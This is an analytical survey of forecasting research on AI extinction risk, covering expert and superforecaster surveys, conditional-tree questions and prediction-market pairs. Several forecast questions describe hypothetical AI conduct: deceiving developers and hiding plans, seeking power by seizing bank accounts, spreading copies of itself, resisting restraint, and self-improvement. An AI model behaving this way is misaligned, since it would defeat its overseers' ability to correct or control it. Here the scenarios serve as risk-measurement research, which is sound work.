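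Experts and superforecasters differed somewhat. The experts expected the largest AI experiment by 2024 to cost about $65 million, while the superforecasters expected $35 million. The experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For the three bestsellers, the experts' median was 2038 and the superforecasters' was 2050. Karger interprets these forecasts as broad agreement that AI would advance quickly. The two groups disagreed much more about explosive economic growth and about whether regulation and caution would keep powerful systems under control.

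This pattern may reflect the bias that the 2025 paper suggests, in which people make extreme long-range forecasts because nobody will check them. Karger's remarks in the interview suggest an explanation that doesn't involve bias. An exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, so people who expect very different futures can reasonably make the same forecast for two years ahead. Both explanations could be true, and the tournament data don't separate them. Under either one, the short-range results were unlikely to settle the argument about 2100. When the institute later scored the first short-range forecasts, accuracy was unrelated to views on long-range risk.

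The organizers tried to include crux questions whose answers in 2024 would be informative about 2030 or 2100, but they chose them by judgment, without measuring how informative each one was. In its plans for further research, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that at least some of the questions had failed. If worried and unworried people expect the same result in 2030, the result can't be used to tell which group is right about 2100.

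A question on which both sides agree can still be a crux. Suppose a skeptic and a worried expert both give an AI incident a 10% chance, and both would triple their estimate of extinction risk if it happened. The incident would change both estimates, but it wouldn't show which of them was right, since they gave it the same probability. To find such questions, researchers need to know what each person would believe given each answer, which the tournament's organizers hadn't asked.

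The Forecasting Research Institute therefore planned to develop formal measures of question quality and to ask people how short-range results would change their long-range forecasts. It also wanted debates where the two sides agree in advance on which cruxes would move them, and where each side must show that it understands the other's arguments before rebutting them. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 grew out of these plans. The institute had begun work on the conditional-tree study in May 2022, a month before the tournament opened, so that study did not start as a response to the tournament.

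## Expert interviews: the conditional-tree study

In the conditional-tree study, which ran until October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues asked people who had thought about AI risk which events would worry them most. They then measured how informative those events were to skeptical superforecasters and to concerned experts. Among the questions due by 2030, the one with the highest average score in both groups was about an incident in which AI systems prevent large numbers of people from using their bank accounts, taking part in elections or traveling freely, although one person accounted for almost all of the superforecasters' score.

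### How the interviews worked

The researchers found their 21 experts through recommendations from funders and contacts. They wanted a mix of views on how high the risk was and how soon advanced AI would arrive, but thirteen of the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. To represent lower estimates, the researchers added three superforecasters who had been especially active in the 2022 tournament.

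Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee began by giving their probability of extinction and describing the forces that might raise or lower it. The interviewer then asked what could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that would greatly raise that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewee listed several events, chose the best or combined a few, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming that event had happened. They repeated this for a second and a third date, so the tree followed one path of growing danger over several decades. People who started with a very high estimate sometimes looked for reassuring events instead. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions.

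On average, an event multiplied the interviewee's estimate by 1.89. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, beyond the 10% minimum, and later wished they had, because calculating value of information requires that number. They also noticed that when they asked for cruxes, interviewees often gave red flags instead, tending to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than milder, more likely ones.

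A team at the institute wrote the precise questions so that interviewees did not have to. The team tried to preserve each original idea while changing thresholds or removing conditions that made a "yes" or "no" too certain. The published total of 75 questions includes 15 that the team never finished, a few of them because they were too similar to others.

### Screening and surveys

A careful rating takes about 20 minutes per question, so the researchers first asked eight skeptical superforecasters for snap judgments that took about a minute each. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who knew the concerned experts' views well, ranked the questions on those experts' behalf to save them time.

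The researchers chose the 13 questions in the main survey for several reasons. Some had scored well with one or both groups, and others seemed likely to change the disagreement between the groups. Two were popular questions from Metaculus. To check the screening, the researchers drew another two at random from the questions that both groups had ranked in the bottom half.

One of these random picks was whether AI systems would be buying goods for companies autonomously by 2030. Actual experts rated it second among the 2030 questions. The stand-ins were evidently a poor guide, and some of the questions they rejected might have scored higher than the ones the experts saw.

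The eight superforecasters answered all 13 questions in July 2023. They had already argued about AI risk at length with much more worried people in the adversarial collaboration. The 11 experts each answered three or six randomly selected questions, so each question received only four to six expert ratings. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters rated another eight popular questions from forecasting platforms and two interview questions that the screening had eliminated. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

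### Administrative disempowerment: from interview to criteria

Each interview question has a code with two letters for the interviewee and two digits for the year. One interviewee, CX, supplied the 2030 question that scored highest with both groups (CX30), as well as the highest-scoring question for any date among superforecasters (CX50) and among experts (CX70). In CX's tree, AI shuts people out of parts of ordinary life by 2030. By 2050 it causes mass deaths, and the response is inadequate. By 2070 there is still no aligned AGI, meaning AGI that reliably pursues the goals its developers intended.

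CX described the 2030 event as a warning shot in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some administrative area, for example by putting them on a blacklist. It had to cause significant harm, and the response had to be insufficient, such as a poor workaround or security theater. The question writers turned this into five conditions, any one of which is enough for a "yes" by 2030:

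| Area | What AI systems would have to do | Comparison offered to forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Keep at least 1% of a country's population from a non-trivial part of their assets for a year, or keep domestic entities from assets worth 0.5% of GDP for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime |
| Voting | Prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens of a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election | Felony convictions disenfranchise about 2.5% of the US voting-age population |
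| Movement | Restrict the travel of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016 |
| Internet | Restrict access to the internet, or to lawful parts of it, for more than 10% of a population for three months | None |
| Housing and work | Legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year | About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry |

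The numbers make the question much easier to resolve, but they also change what it covers. The criteria don't require AI to malfunction or act against its operators' wishes. A government that deliberately used AI to stop 3% of its residents from traveling would apparently meet the criteria. Some forecasters might see that as a step toward losing control of AI, while others might see it as an authoritarian government using a new tool. This ambiguity may be one reason people disagreed so much about what the event would mean.

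The writers also removed the insufficient response. That fits their policy of dropping conditions that make a "yes" too unlikely, but it makes the direction of the update harder to interpret. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, asked why experts would expect more risk after a warning shot, which might frighten leaders and the public into taking the danger seriously. The researchers replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that those few might have thought this kind of incident would not provoke a useful response or would be hard to recover from. They added that in the adversarial collaboration, which asked about incidents with many deaths or great damage, an overlapping group of concerned participants expected such incidents to lower the risk.

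The interviews suggest a further explanation. Several people who proposed an incident also specified a poor response to it, so a large part of their warning was that people would fail to act. The interviewee JL imagined deceptive AI causing deaths or economic losses while politicians showed little interest. HS imagined companies ignoring feedback, so that their AI kept causing damage on the scale of a major oil spill.

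The interviewee MD described the opposite case, an AI disaster that led the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely on alignment. The finished question asks whether a suitable international organization exists by 2050 and doesn't mention a disaster. CX30 includes an incident but no response to it, so neither question can measure how much a forecaster's estimate depends on what people do after something goes wrong.

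### Deception, power-seeking and a million deaths

The first version of the question on deceptive AI (ZD30) was about a deployed system doing "something bad/deceptive" and an analysis then finding that it wasn't a mistake. The final version has three routes to a "yes" by 2030. In one, a system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers didn't intend, and an official or company inquiry reports that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively toward its developers or deployers. In another, the unintended action causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that the system was hiding its plans from people or deceiving people about them. The $10,000 threshold is less than the cost of a non-fatal workplace injury to a UK employer, which is about $14,000.

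The third route requires only that a top lab publicly report deceptive behavior, or something equivalent, by one of its state-of-the-art systems. It doesn't require any damage or inquiry. McCaslin and colleagues' short summary of ZD30 is much narrower than the full criteria, because it describes a finding that follows "a costly incident". A forecaster who relied on the summary could consider the event less likely and more alarming than someone who noticed the third route would.

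The power-seeking question (ZA50) is whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has sought power. Qualifying behaviors include acquiring a large amount of computing power, taking control of a bank account, trying to manipulate people into acting for it, breaking into the controls of a factory, interfering with weapons, hacking, spreading copies of itself, and resisting its developers' attempts to restrain it. The system must act autonomously, but it need not succeed in manipulating anyone or cause any harm. The wording does not strictly require the developers to act because of this behavior.

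CX50 is far more extreme. It requires that AI systems cause more than a million deaths by 2050, in one incident or in several related ones within a year. A panel must find that the people nominally in control didn't intend the deaths. Within two years, a panel must also judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10%.

CX50 keeps the condition that the response to the disaster fails, which CX30 dropped. A disaster that killed a million people but led to effective controls would count as a "no", as would a future with no disaster. A large update on CX50 therefore doesn't show that mass deaths alone would make a forecaster more worried about extinction. Much of the update could come from learning that governments had seen a million people die and still achieved almost nothing.

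McCaslin and colleagues later opened CX30, ZA50 and CX50 to the public on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

### The ratings

In the table below, relative risk is a forecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by their current estimate. Every figure is a group average. The last two questions are not about incidents, but they had the experts' highest scores.

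| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Relative risk | POM VOI | Experts: chance | Relative risk | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 (CX30) | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Deceptive AI by 2030 (ZD30) | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| Shutdown after power-seeking by 2050 (ZA50) | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| A million deaths, ineffectual response by 2050 (CX50) | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
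| High AI spending, alignment hard, little political attention by 2070 (VL70) | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 (CX70) | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

The experts thought CX30, ZD30 and ZA50 more likely than the superforecasters did, and their estimates of extinction risk would rise by smaller multiples if these events happened. The smaller multiples are partly unavoidable, because someone who already puts extinction at 17% cannot multiply that by more than about six. Similarly, someone who gives an event a 66% chance cannot expect it to raise their estimate by more than about half.

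According to McCaslin and colleagues, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction, currently 17%, would rise to 1.4 times that level, or roughly 24%, after a power-seeking shutdown. If none occurred by 2050, the estimate would fall to 0.6 times its present level, or roughly 10%. Both changes are about seven percentage points.

Answers varied widely, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no two questions' average scores differed statistically significantly in either group, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample.

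### The forecaster behind CX30's high score

Seven of the eight superforecasters thought CX30 was fairly likely and not very informative. On average they gave it an 18% chance, and their mean relative risk was about 1. If it happened, three would not change their estimate of extinction risk, and one would lower it.

The eighth gave the incident a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This person's POM VOI for CX30 was about 25%, which contributes 3.1 of the 3.55 percentage points in the eight-person average. The other seven average about 0.5%.

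CX30 was both a red flag and an excellent crux for this person. The score is so high because half of their estimated extinction risk came from scenarios in which extinction follows the incident (0.5% × 10% is half of 0.1%). Reaching 2030 without the incident would therefore halve their estimate to about 0.05%.

McCaslin and colleagues looked for a simple mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that the answer was probably genuine. They kept it in the average because, in a sample this small, one unusual person might represent a real faction in a larger population. This is a reasonable argument for publishing the answer but a weaker one for calling CX30 the superforecasters' best 2030 question, particularly as the same person's one-minute answers two months earlier had given it a score of only 1.8%.

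Among the other seven superforecasters, CX30 would rank below a question about biological weapons (CQ30). CQ30 asks whether, by 2030, at least 60% of an expert panel will think that creating a pathogen that threatens human extinction is already possible or probably will be within 70 years. At least 30% must also think that somebody could probably make one for less than $5 million. The question does not mention AI. The outlier scored it 1.2%, so the others must have averaged about 1.4%, nearly three times their average for CX30.

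The researchers also tested the ranking by repeatedly resampling the answers, and CX30 beat the other 2030 questions in 83% of the comparisons. This gives the ranking only limited support because, if the simulation drew eight people at a time with replacement, as is usual, the outlier would appear in about two-thirds of the samples and push CX30 to the top in most of those.

CX50's first place also depends on one strong opinion. This weakens the study's tentative finding that superforecasters prefer questions about concrete harm, because CX30 and CX50 are the two clearest examples of that preference. In the resampling test, the superforecasters' most robust question was ZA50, in which an AI system could seek power and lose its developers' trust without hurting anyone.

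The experts' top score for CX30 has broader support. One of the five who rated it was also an outlier, who gave the event a 5% chance and would triple their estimate of extinction if it happened, but most of the others found the question informative too. Still, five people is a very small sample, and even for them CX30 would remove only a little over 1% of their uncertainty.

### Why the averages don't describe a person

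The superforecasters' row for CX30 shows that a row of the table can't be read as the beliefs of a typical forecaster. For any one person, the ceiling on conditional forecasts keeps an event's probability times its relative risk at or below 1. Here the product is 16% × 13.4, or about 2.1, which would make extinction following the incident about twice as likely as extinction of any kind.

The impossible result comes from combining a high probability from seven people with an enormous multiplier from the eighth. None of the eight made this error individually. The survey asked them to correct any forecasts that contradicted each other, and the outlier's own numbers are consistent, since 0.5% × 100 = 50%. CX50 has the same problem, since 6% × 23.2 is about 139%.

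The group's average views on CX30 are arithmetically possible but misleading, because hardly any expert expected to learn as much from the question as those averages imply. An expert who held exactly the average views would put extinction at 16.8%, the incident at 37% and the relative risk at 1.9. The incident would raise that expert's estimate of extinction to about 32%, and its absence would lower it to about 8%. This hypothetical expert's POM VOI would be about 10%, but the real experts averaged 1.26%, because those who would have changed their minds most were not the ones who thought the incident likely.

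The POM VOI columns avoid this error, since the researchers scored each person before averaging.

### Four events in combination

The ratings so far treat each event separately, but a conditional tree should show what happens when one follows another. Between February and May 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered the 16 possible scenarios in which each of four events does or doesn't happen: CX30, the pathogen question, ZA50 and CX50. They gave the scenarios probabilities totaling 100% and estimated the chance of extinction in each one. The experts didn't do this, so the study has no complete tree for them.

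The group's estimate of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. McCaslin and colleagues also published a simpler tree with only the pathogen and million-deaths questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both events would happen. Their estimate of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.2% if both did and fall by about half if neither did.

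The group's risk estimate would be 10.7 times as high after all four events, even though the table lists a relative risk of 23.2 for the million deaths alone. The two figures are averaged differently. The 23.2 is the mean of each person's own multiplier, so one person who starts near zero and makes a huge jump can dominate it. For the scenarios, the researchers averaged the estimates first and then calculated one multiplier for the group, which gives most weight to people with higher estimates. The forecasters also answered months apart and may have changed their minds.

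The starting estimate of 0.94% is much higher than the July 2023 estimate of 0.25%. Two people had raised their forecasts in between, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that recent events or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios may have persuaded them.

Those two increases explain most of the difference. The eight original forecasts added up to about 2 percentage points, and the increases bring the total to about 5.5, an average of 0.79 across the seven participants. The rest of the difference probably arises because the researchers averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the risks within them separately, then multiplied the averages to get the group's estimate. The forecaster at 4.2% accounts for at least three-quarters of the 5.5 points, so the group's tree probably reflects that person's views more than anyone else's.

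### Comparison with popular platform questions

Interviewing experts is expensive, so the method is worthwhile only if it produces better questions than those available for free. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, chosen mainly by number of forecasters. They left out questions directly about extinction from AI. Only the superforecasters rated both sets.

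Among questions due to resolve by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. The best popular question, with a POM VOI of 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. Questions about whether AI could generate a full-length film or beat a top grandmaster at chess scored almost zero.

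This result does not depend entirely on the CX30 outlier. The seven interview questions for 2030 have an average POM VOI of about 1.2%. Replacing CX30's score with the average from the other seven superforecasters lowers that to about 0.8%, still roughly six times the average for the popular questions.

The comparison was uneven, though, because the interview questions had been screened for informativeness, partly by these same superforecasters, while the researchers picked the platform questions for their popularity. The two interview questions they drew at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best platform questions. Screening a few hundred platform questions this way might have found some good cruxes with less effort. But the one-minute scores for 2030 questions predicted the later ratings so poorly that the screening may not have given the interview questions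 much advantage.

About a third of the interview questions concerned harm from AI, compared with a tenth of the platform questions. Platform users were more interested in technical progress and investment. They have little reason to look for cruxes, and a question about AI-made films can be popular just because people want to know the answer.

Some questions that interviewees proposed already existed on a platform in almost the same form, such as one about an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. But when one of the researchers compared 31 of the interview prompts on alignment with the platform questions, only two had a close match. The gaps were largest for AI systems that seek power and for developers' attitudes to alignment.

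### Later dates and alignment

The experts learned much more from questions about the second half of the century than from those about 2030. Their average POM VOI was 5.9% for the later questions and 0.63% for the earlier ones (p = .043), and the difference remained when the researchers removed any single question or person. The superforecasters' averages were 1.5% and 1.2%, too close to suggest a real difference.

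The experts' two highest-scoring questions concerned alignment in 2070. VL70 describes a world that has spent $1 trillion on computing for AI. In that scenario, most members of an expert panel strongly agree that alignment appears difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous, while the US Congress gives the subject much less attention than it gave the pandemic in 2021.

CX70 resolves as "yes" if by 2070 there is no AI system that does well on tests of general knowledge, programming and alignment and that safety researchers are confident is truly aligned. That could mean every advanced system is untrustworthy, or that nobody has built one. A "yes" would raise the experts' estimate of extinction risk to 1.5 times its present level and lower the superforecasters' to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI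 as a sign that AGI didn't exist.

CX70's very high score with the experts may have another cause. If misaligned AI kills everyone in 2055, there will be no aligned AGI for safety researchers to assess in 2070. The answer to CX70 would be partly a consequence of the extinction it is supposed to help predict. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a later essay that builds on the institute's work, recommends banning cruxes whose measurement criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question. The overlap here is indirect, but it could still inflate the score.

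Questions that resolve later tend to reveal more about 2100 because less time is left for things to change, but they are less useful as warnings. An expert who expects dangerous AI in the 2030s gains little from a crux that resolves in 2070, even if it scores well. For incidents before 2030, the experts' highest score was 1.26%, for CX30, so even the best early warning in the study would remove very little of their uncertainty.

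### Cheaper ways to find cruxes

The institute needed more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and several surveys to produce these results. The experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions, and suggest that language models could do some of the writing or screening.

An early test of that idea, at the forecasting conference Manifest in 2023, was encouraging. Half of the people in one session wrote cruxes for difficult questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half made forecasts on those cruxes and on others written by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* reports that the model's cruxes scored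 higher on average, although the test was very small.

The same essay raises a problem that better writing wouldn't solve, which is that two people may break up a subject in different ways. One might think that the response to any crisis depends on how competent institutions are, and so would learn nearly the same thing from two questions about different crises. The other might treat the crises as unrelated and need both answers. The essay proposes that each person forecast on the other's tree, rather than both using a single tree, as a starting point for discussing why they disagree. In the conditional-tree study, both groups of survey respondents were given questions from other people's trees, but they had no trees of their own in the survey to compare them with.

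*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a larger scale, without relying on what people say they would believe. The researchers took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight models to write, for each question, a crux that would resolve within a 30-day period. Another AI system then determined when and how each crux had resolved. The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after, and used KL divergence to measure the change. Each crux shows only the update for the answer that occurred, but the average over many cruxes estimates their value of information.

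More capable models wrote cruxes that moved the markets more, with a correlation of 0.90 between the cruxes' value and other measures of the models' ability. The best three, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the weaker models did not clearly beat it. Newer models may do better. The method needs an active market and cruxes that resolve within weeks, so it can't yet rate a 2030 incident as a crux for extinction by 2100.

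## Open forecasting platforms: Metaculus conditional pairs

In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute put several of its highest-scoring conditional-tree questions on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money called mana. Anyone could forecast on them and keep revising their answers for decades, but few people took part. The question about extinction had 76 forecasters on Metaculus by October 2025, and by May 2026 only two people had traded on the Manifold market that links the other events to extinction.

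### How a pair resolves and what it implies

Metaculus builds each conditional pair from two yes-or-no questions already on the site, a parent and a child. It explains the scoring with an example in which the parent is whether it rains today and the child is whether it rains tomorrow. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the "if no" forecast, so that forecast is never scored. If tomorrow is then dry, the "if yes" forecast resolves as "no", and Metaculus scores it like any other forecast.

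The same procedure takes most of a century when the parent is an AI incident by 2030 and the child is extinction by 2100. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus will annul one branch, and the accuracy of the forecasts on that branch can never be checked. Forecasters on the other branch will normally wait until 2100 for a score.

A pair also implies an overall probability for the child question. When Metaculus launched the feature in 2023, its users gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Suppose they also gave Bing a 10% chance of reaching 5%. The implied chance for Alphabet is then 10% × 56% + 90% × 44%, or 45.2%, which can be compared with the direct forecast on the Alphabet question. Whatever the forecast for Bing, the implied chance must lie between 44% and 56%, so a direct forecast of 30% would contradict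 the pair.

This check is less reliable for a crowd than for one person. Metaculus' community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and medians can be inconsistent with each other even when each forecaster's own predictions are consistent. The three forecasters below are hypothetical.

| | Chance of incident | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Catastrophe overall |
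|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Forecaster B | 1% | 40% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Forecaster C | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Median | 50% | 40% | 0% | 1.8% |

Each forecaster's answers are consistent, but the first three medians imply a 20% chance of catastrophe, eleven times the median in the last column. On a real platform, different people may also have answered each question, months apart. A mismatch is a reason to look at who forecast what, but it doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

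### The tree-study questions in public

Metaculus lists ten questions in the institute's series, but the description accounts for only nine: the extinction question, four questions about earlier events, and four conditional pairs, each linking one of those events to extinction. The institute therefore asked the public how each event relates to extinction, as well as how likely the event is. McCaslin and colleagues name the four events as administrative disempowerment by 2030, revenue from deep learning doubling every two years from 2023 to 2030, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050, and an inadequate response to an AI disaster that kills a million people by 2050.

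The user lbiii (2024) posted the extinction question under the title *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* In January 2025, Metaculus showed a median of 1% from 44 forecasters, but a mean of 19.1%, so the more worried half must have averaged about 37%. The crowd evidently contained the same two camps as the institute's studies, and the median did not reflect the more worried one. By October 2025 the community prediction was 2%, with 76 forecasters, but the new forecasters could have caused that rise without anyone changing their mind.

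The questions about earlier events had even fewer forecasters. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment* had 16 forecasters and a community prediction of 7.9%, with the middle half of the forecasts between 3% and 23%. Manifold's version had five traders and a price of 34%. In the tree study, the averages were 16% for the superforecasters and 37% for the experts. One commenter on Manifold objected that the title sounds like AI taking over a national government, which is far from the actual criteria. People who forecast from the title alone would probably give too low a probability.

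The platforms agreed more closely about power-seeking. On Metaculus, 12 forecasters gave a 70% chance in October 2024 that developers would shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050. The price on Manifold, where eight people had traded, was 66%. Both figures are higher than the tree study's averages of 38% for the superforecasters and 54% for the experts.

The institute changed the question about a million deaths when moving it to the platforms. The study's version required both the disaster and an inadequate response, whereas the public version assumes the disaster and concerns only the response. On Metaculus, 22 forecasters put the chance of an inadequate response at 69% in early 2025, and 34 forecasters put it at 80% by October. Neither figure is comparable to the superforecasters' 6% for the original question.

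The change also means that both branches of the conditional pair now assume AI has killed a million people, so the pair doesn't cover the future in which this never happens. If Metaculus annuls the parent question in that future, as the question's wording suggests, it presumably won't score either branch.

The Metaculus pairs themselves had not received much attention when the LessWrong post *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* surveyed the AI questions on both platforms. Manifold combines all four links in a single market, which had these prices in May 2026:

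| Condition | Extinction if yes | Extinction if no |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Response to an AI catastrophe by 2050 is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

All four incidents or trends raise the estimate, but the prices don't fit together. The revenue row implies that the overall chance of extinction is at most 13%, and the shutdown row implies that it is at least 13%, so they agree only if it is certain that revenue will keep doubling and that no power-seeking AI will ever be shut down. With Manifold's own 66% for the shutdown, taken at a different date, the shutdown row implies a 34% chance of extinction. The disempowerment row, with Manifold's 34% for the incident, implies 17%.

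Because there were two traders, the table is better read as one or two people's rough opinions than as a market estimate. Even the jump after administrative disempowerment is larger than the typical Metaculus forecaster's views would allow. Someone who held the community's January 2025 views, 7.9% for the incident and 1% for extinction, could not consistently put the probability of extinction above about 13% if the incident happened.

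### Older questions about smaller and larger catastrophes

Metaculus' Ragnarök series, which began in 2018, has attracted far more people. It defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years, and several of its questions are conditional on such a catastrophe. Each is a single question, with no paired question for the case where the catastrophe doesn't happen.

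Multiplying the answers gives a chain from catastrophe to extinction:

- In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 35% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 (413 forecasters), as the page for the extinction question by jzima (2017) shows.
- They gave a 27% chance in October 2025 that a catastrophe, if it occurred, would be due to a failure of AI (433 forecasters). That makes an AI catastrophe about 9.5% likely.
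- If there is an AI catastrophe, the chance that it reduces the population by at least 95% stood at 45% on Metaculus, with 241 forecasters. This brings the total to about 4.3%.
- If the population falls below 400 million, the chance that extinction follows within 20 years was 22% (44 forecasters), which leaves about 0.9%.

The individual forecasts behind these medians vary widely. For the 95% question, the middle half of forecasts ran from 13% to 86%. When the question about AI as the cause had 384 forecasters, Metaculus showed a range from 10% to 66.6%.

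An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, described Metaculus' extinction forecasts as apparently contradictory. At the time, users gave extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12% chance of losing more than 95% of the population. The last step in the chain above removes much of the conflict, since a 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people. A smaller oddity remains in the late 2025 forecasts, which put the chance of AI reducing humanity below 5,000 at 2% but the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%. A population of a few thousand isn't strictly extinct, but it would be surprising if half of such futures ended in recovery.

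These questions give little warning because the condition and the outcome are two sizes of the same event. Two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions before 2032 have the same problem. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports an 80% chance of a malfunction that kills at least 100 people or costs at least $1 billion, and a 25% chance of one that kills at least 1,000 or costs at least $200 billion. Any malfunction that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so the chance of the larger disaster given the smaller is 31%. That figure includes cases where a single malfunction crosses both thresholds, so it doesn't show how a small disaster in 2027 would change the chance of a larger one later.

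A Manifold market does put the events in sequence. It concerns the time between the 100th human death caused by "agentic" AI and the first AI disaster that kills a billion people. As a commenter pointed out, the market resolves only if such a disaster happens, and few people would expect Manifold to still exist by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel also left the link between smaller AI disasters and a catastrophe out of its headline results. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert in May and June 2026 gave a 62% chance of an AI event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts also forecast an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, but they did so conditional on the speed of AI progress. The median for 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some panelists wrote that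 smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything reached that scale, a belief that a conditional pair could measure.

### The AI Pathways workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a workshop that directly examined the response to an incident. The institute is the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, and it shares a co-founder with Metaculus, the physicist Anthony Aguirre. About 20 experts and Metaculus Pro Forecasters took part over two days, and on average five or six of them answered each question. Will Aldred wrote the workshop's report and later asked why the tree study's experts expected a warning shot to raise the risk.

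Most of the questions were conditional. They concerned either how an intermediate event, such as a warning shot, would change the chance of a policy being adopted, or how a policy would change the chance of something more dangerous.

For the first kind, participants put the chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 at 10%, or 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. They repeatedly reasoned that a disaster would win support for policies that were politically impossible beforehand. But the threshold was low, since any disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%, compared with 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

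One question of the second kind was about AI agents repeatedly improving the software that runs them. Participants gave this a 90% chance if governments did not restrict language models' access to their own programming interfaces, and a 67% chance if governments did. They gave such restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, so their overall forecast was about 88%. Aldred concluded that making these restrictions more likely could have a large impact.

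That conclusion attributes the whole 23-point gap to the policy. A government willing to restrict these interfaces would probably take other precautions with AI, which could account for part of the gap. The forecasts also can't be joined into a chain from incident to catastrophe, because the policy that forecasters considered more likely after a disaster was a limit on computing power, while the second question was about a limit on interfaces. Aldred warned readers not to treat any of the numbers as fully authoritative.

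### Incentives to forecast extinction

A forecaster who thinks extinction has a 10% chance has little reason to enter 10% on Metaculus, because the forecast will be scored only if humanity survives, and then 0% will beat 10%. The same applies to both branches of a conditional pair, so people who care about their scores would push both toward zero, and the gap between them would shrink. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites the commenter Linch, who gave similar reasons to distrust these forecasts. Linch said that nobody has an incentive to do well on them, that forecasters get almost no feedback, and that some have joked about betting low on the more existential questions.

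Manifold has this problem too, and its traders also have little reason to correct the price of a long-term extinction market. Suppose a trader thinks that a price of 10% is too high. They can buy "no" for 90 mana and receive 100 in 2100, a return of about 0.1% a year. A trader who thinks the price is too low can never collect by holding "yes" to the end. This helps explain how a price that reflects only two people's opinions can stay unchanged for years.

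*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* argues that Metaculus avoids the second problem because it is not a market, so forecasting on a distant question doesn't tie up money. Forecasting still takes time, though, and the tree-study questions offer little in return. They belong to what Metaculus calls a question series, which has a leaderboard "for interest and fun" but no prize money or medals.

Manifold's users have tried several ways around these problems. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky created a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, which will be cancelled before then. Traders can profit in the meantime if the price moves their way, so they are betting on what other traders will come to believe. His market stood at 13% when a conventional market on the same outcome stood at 5%. The difference may come from the incentives, or from his market attracting people who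 share his views.

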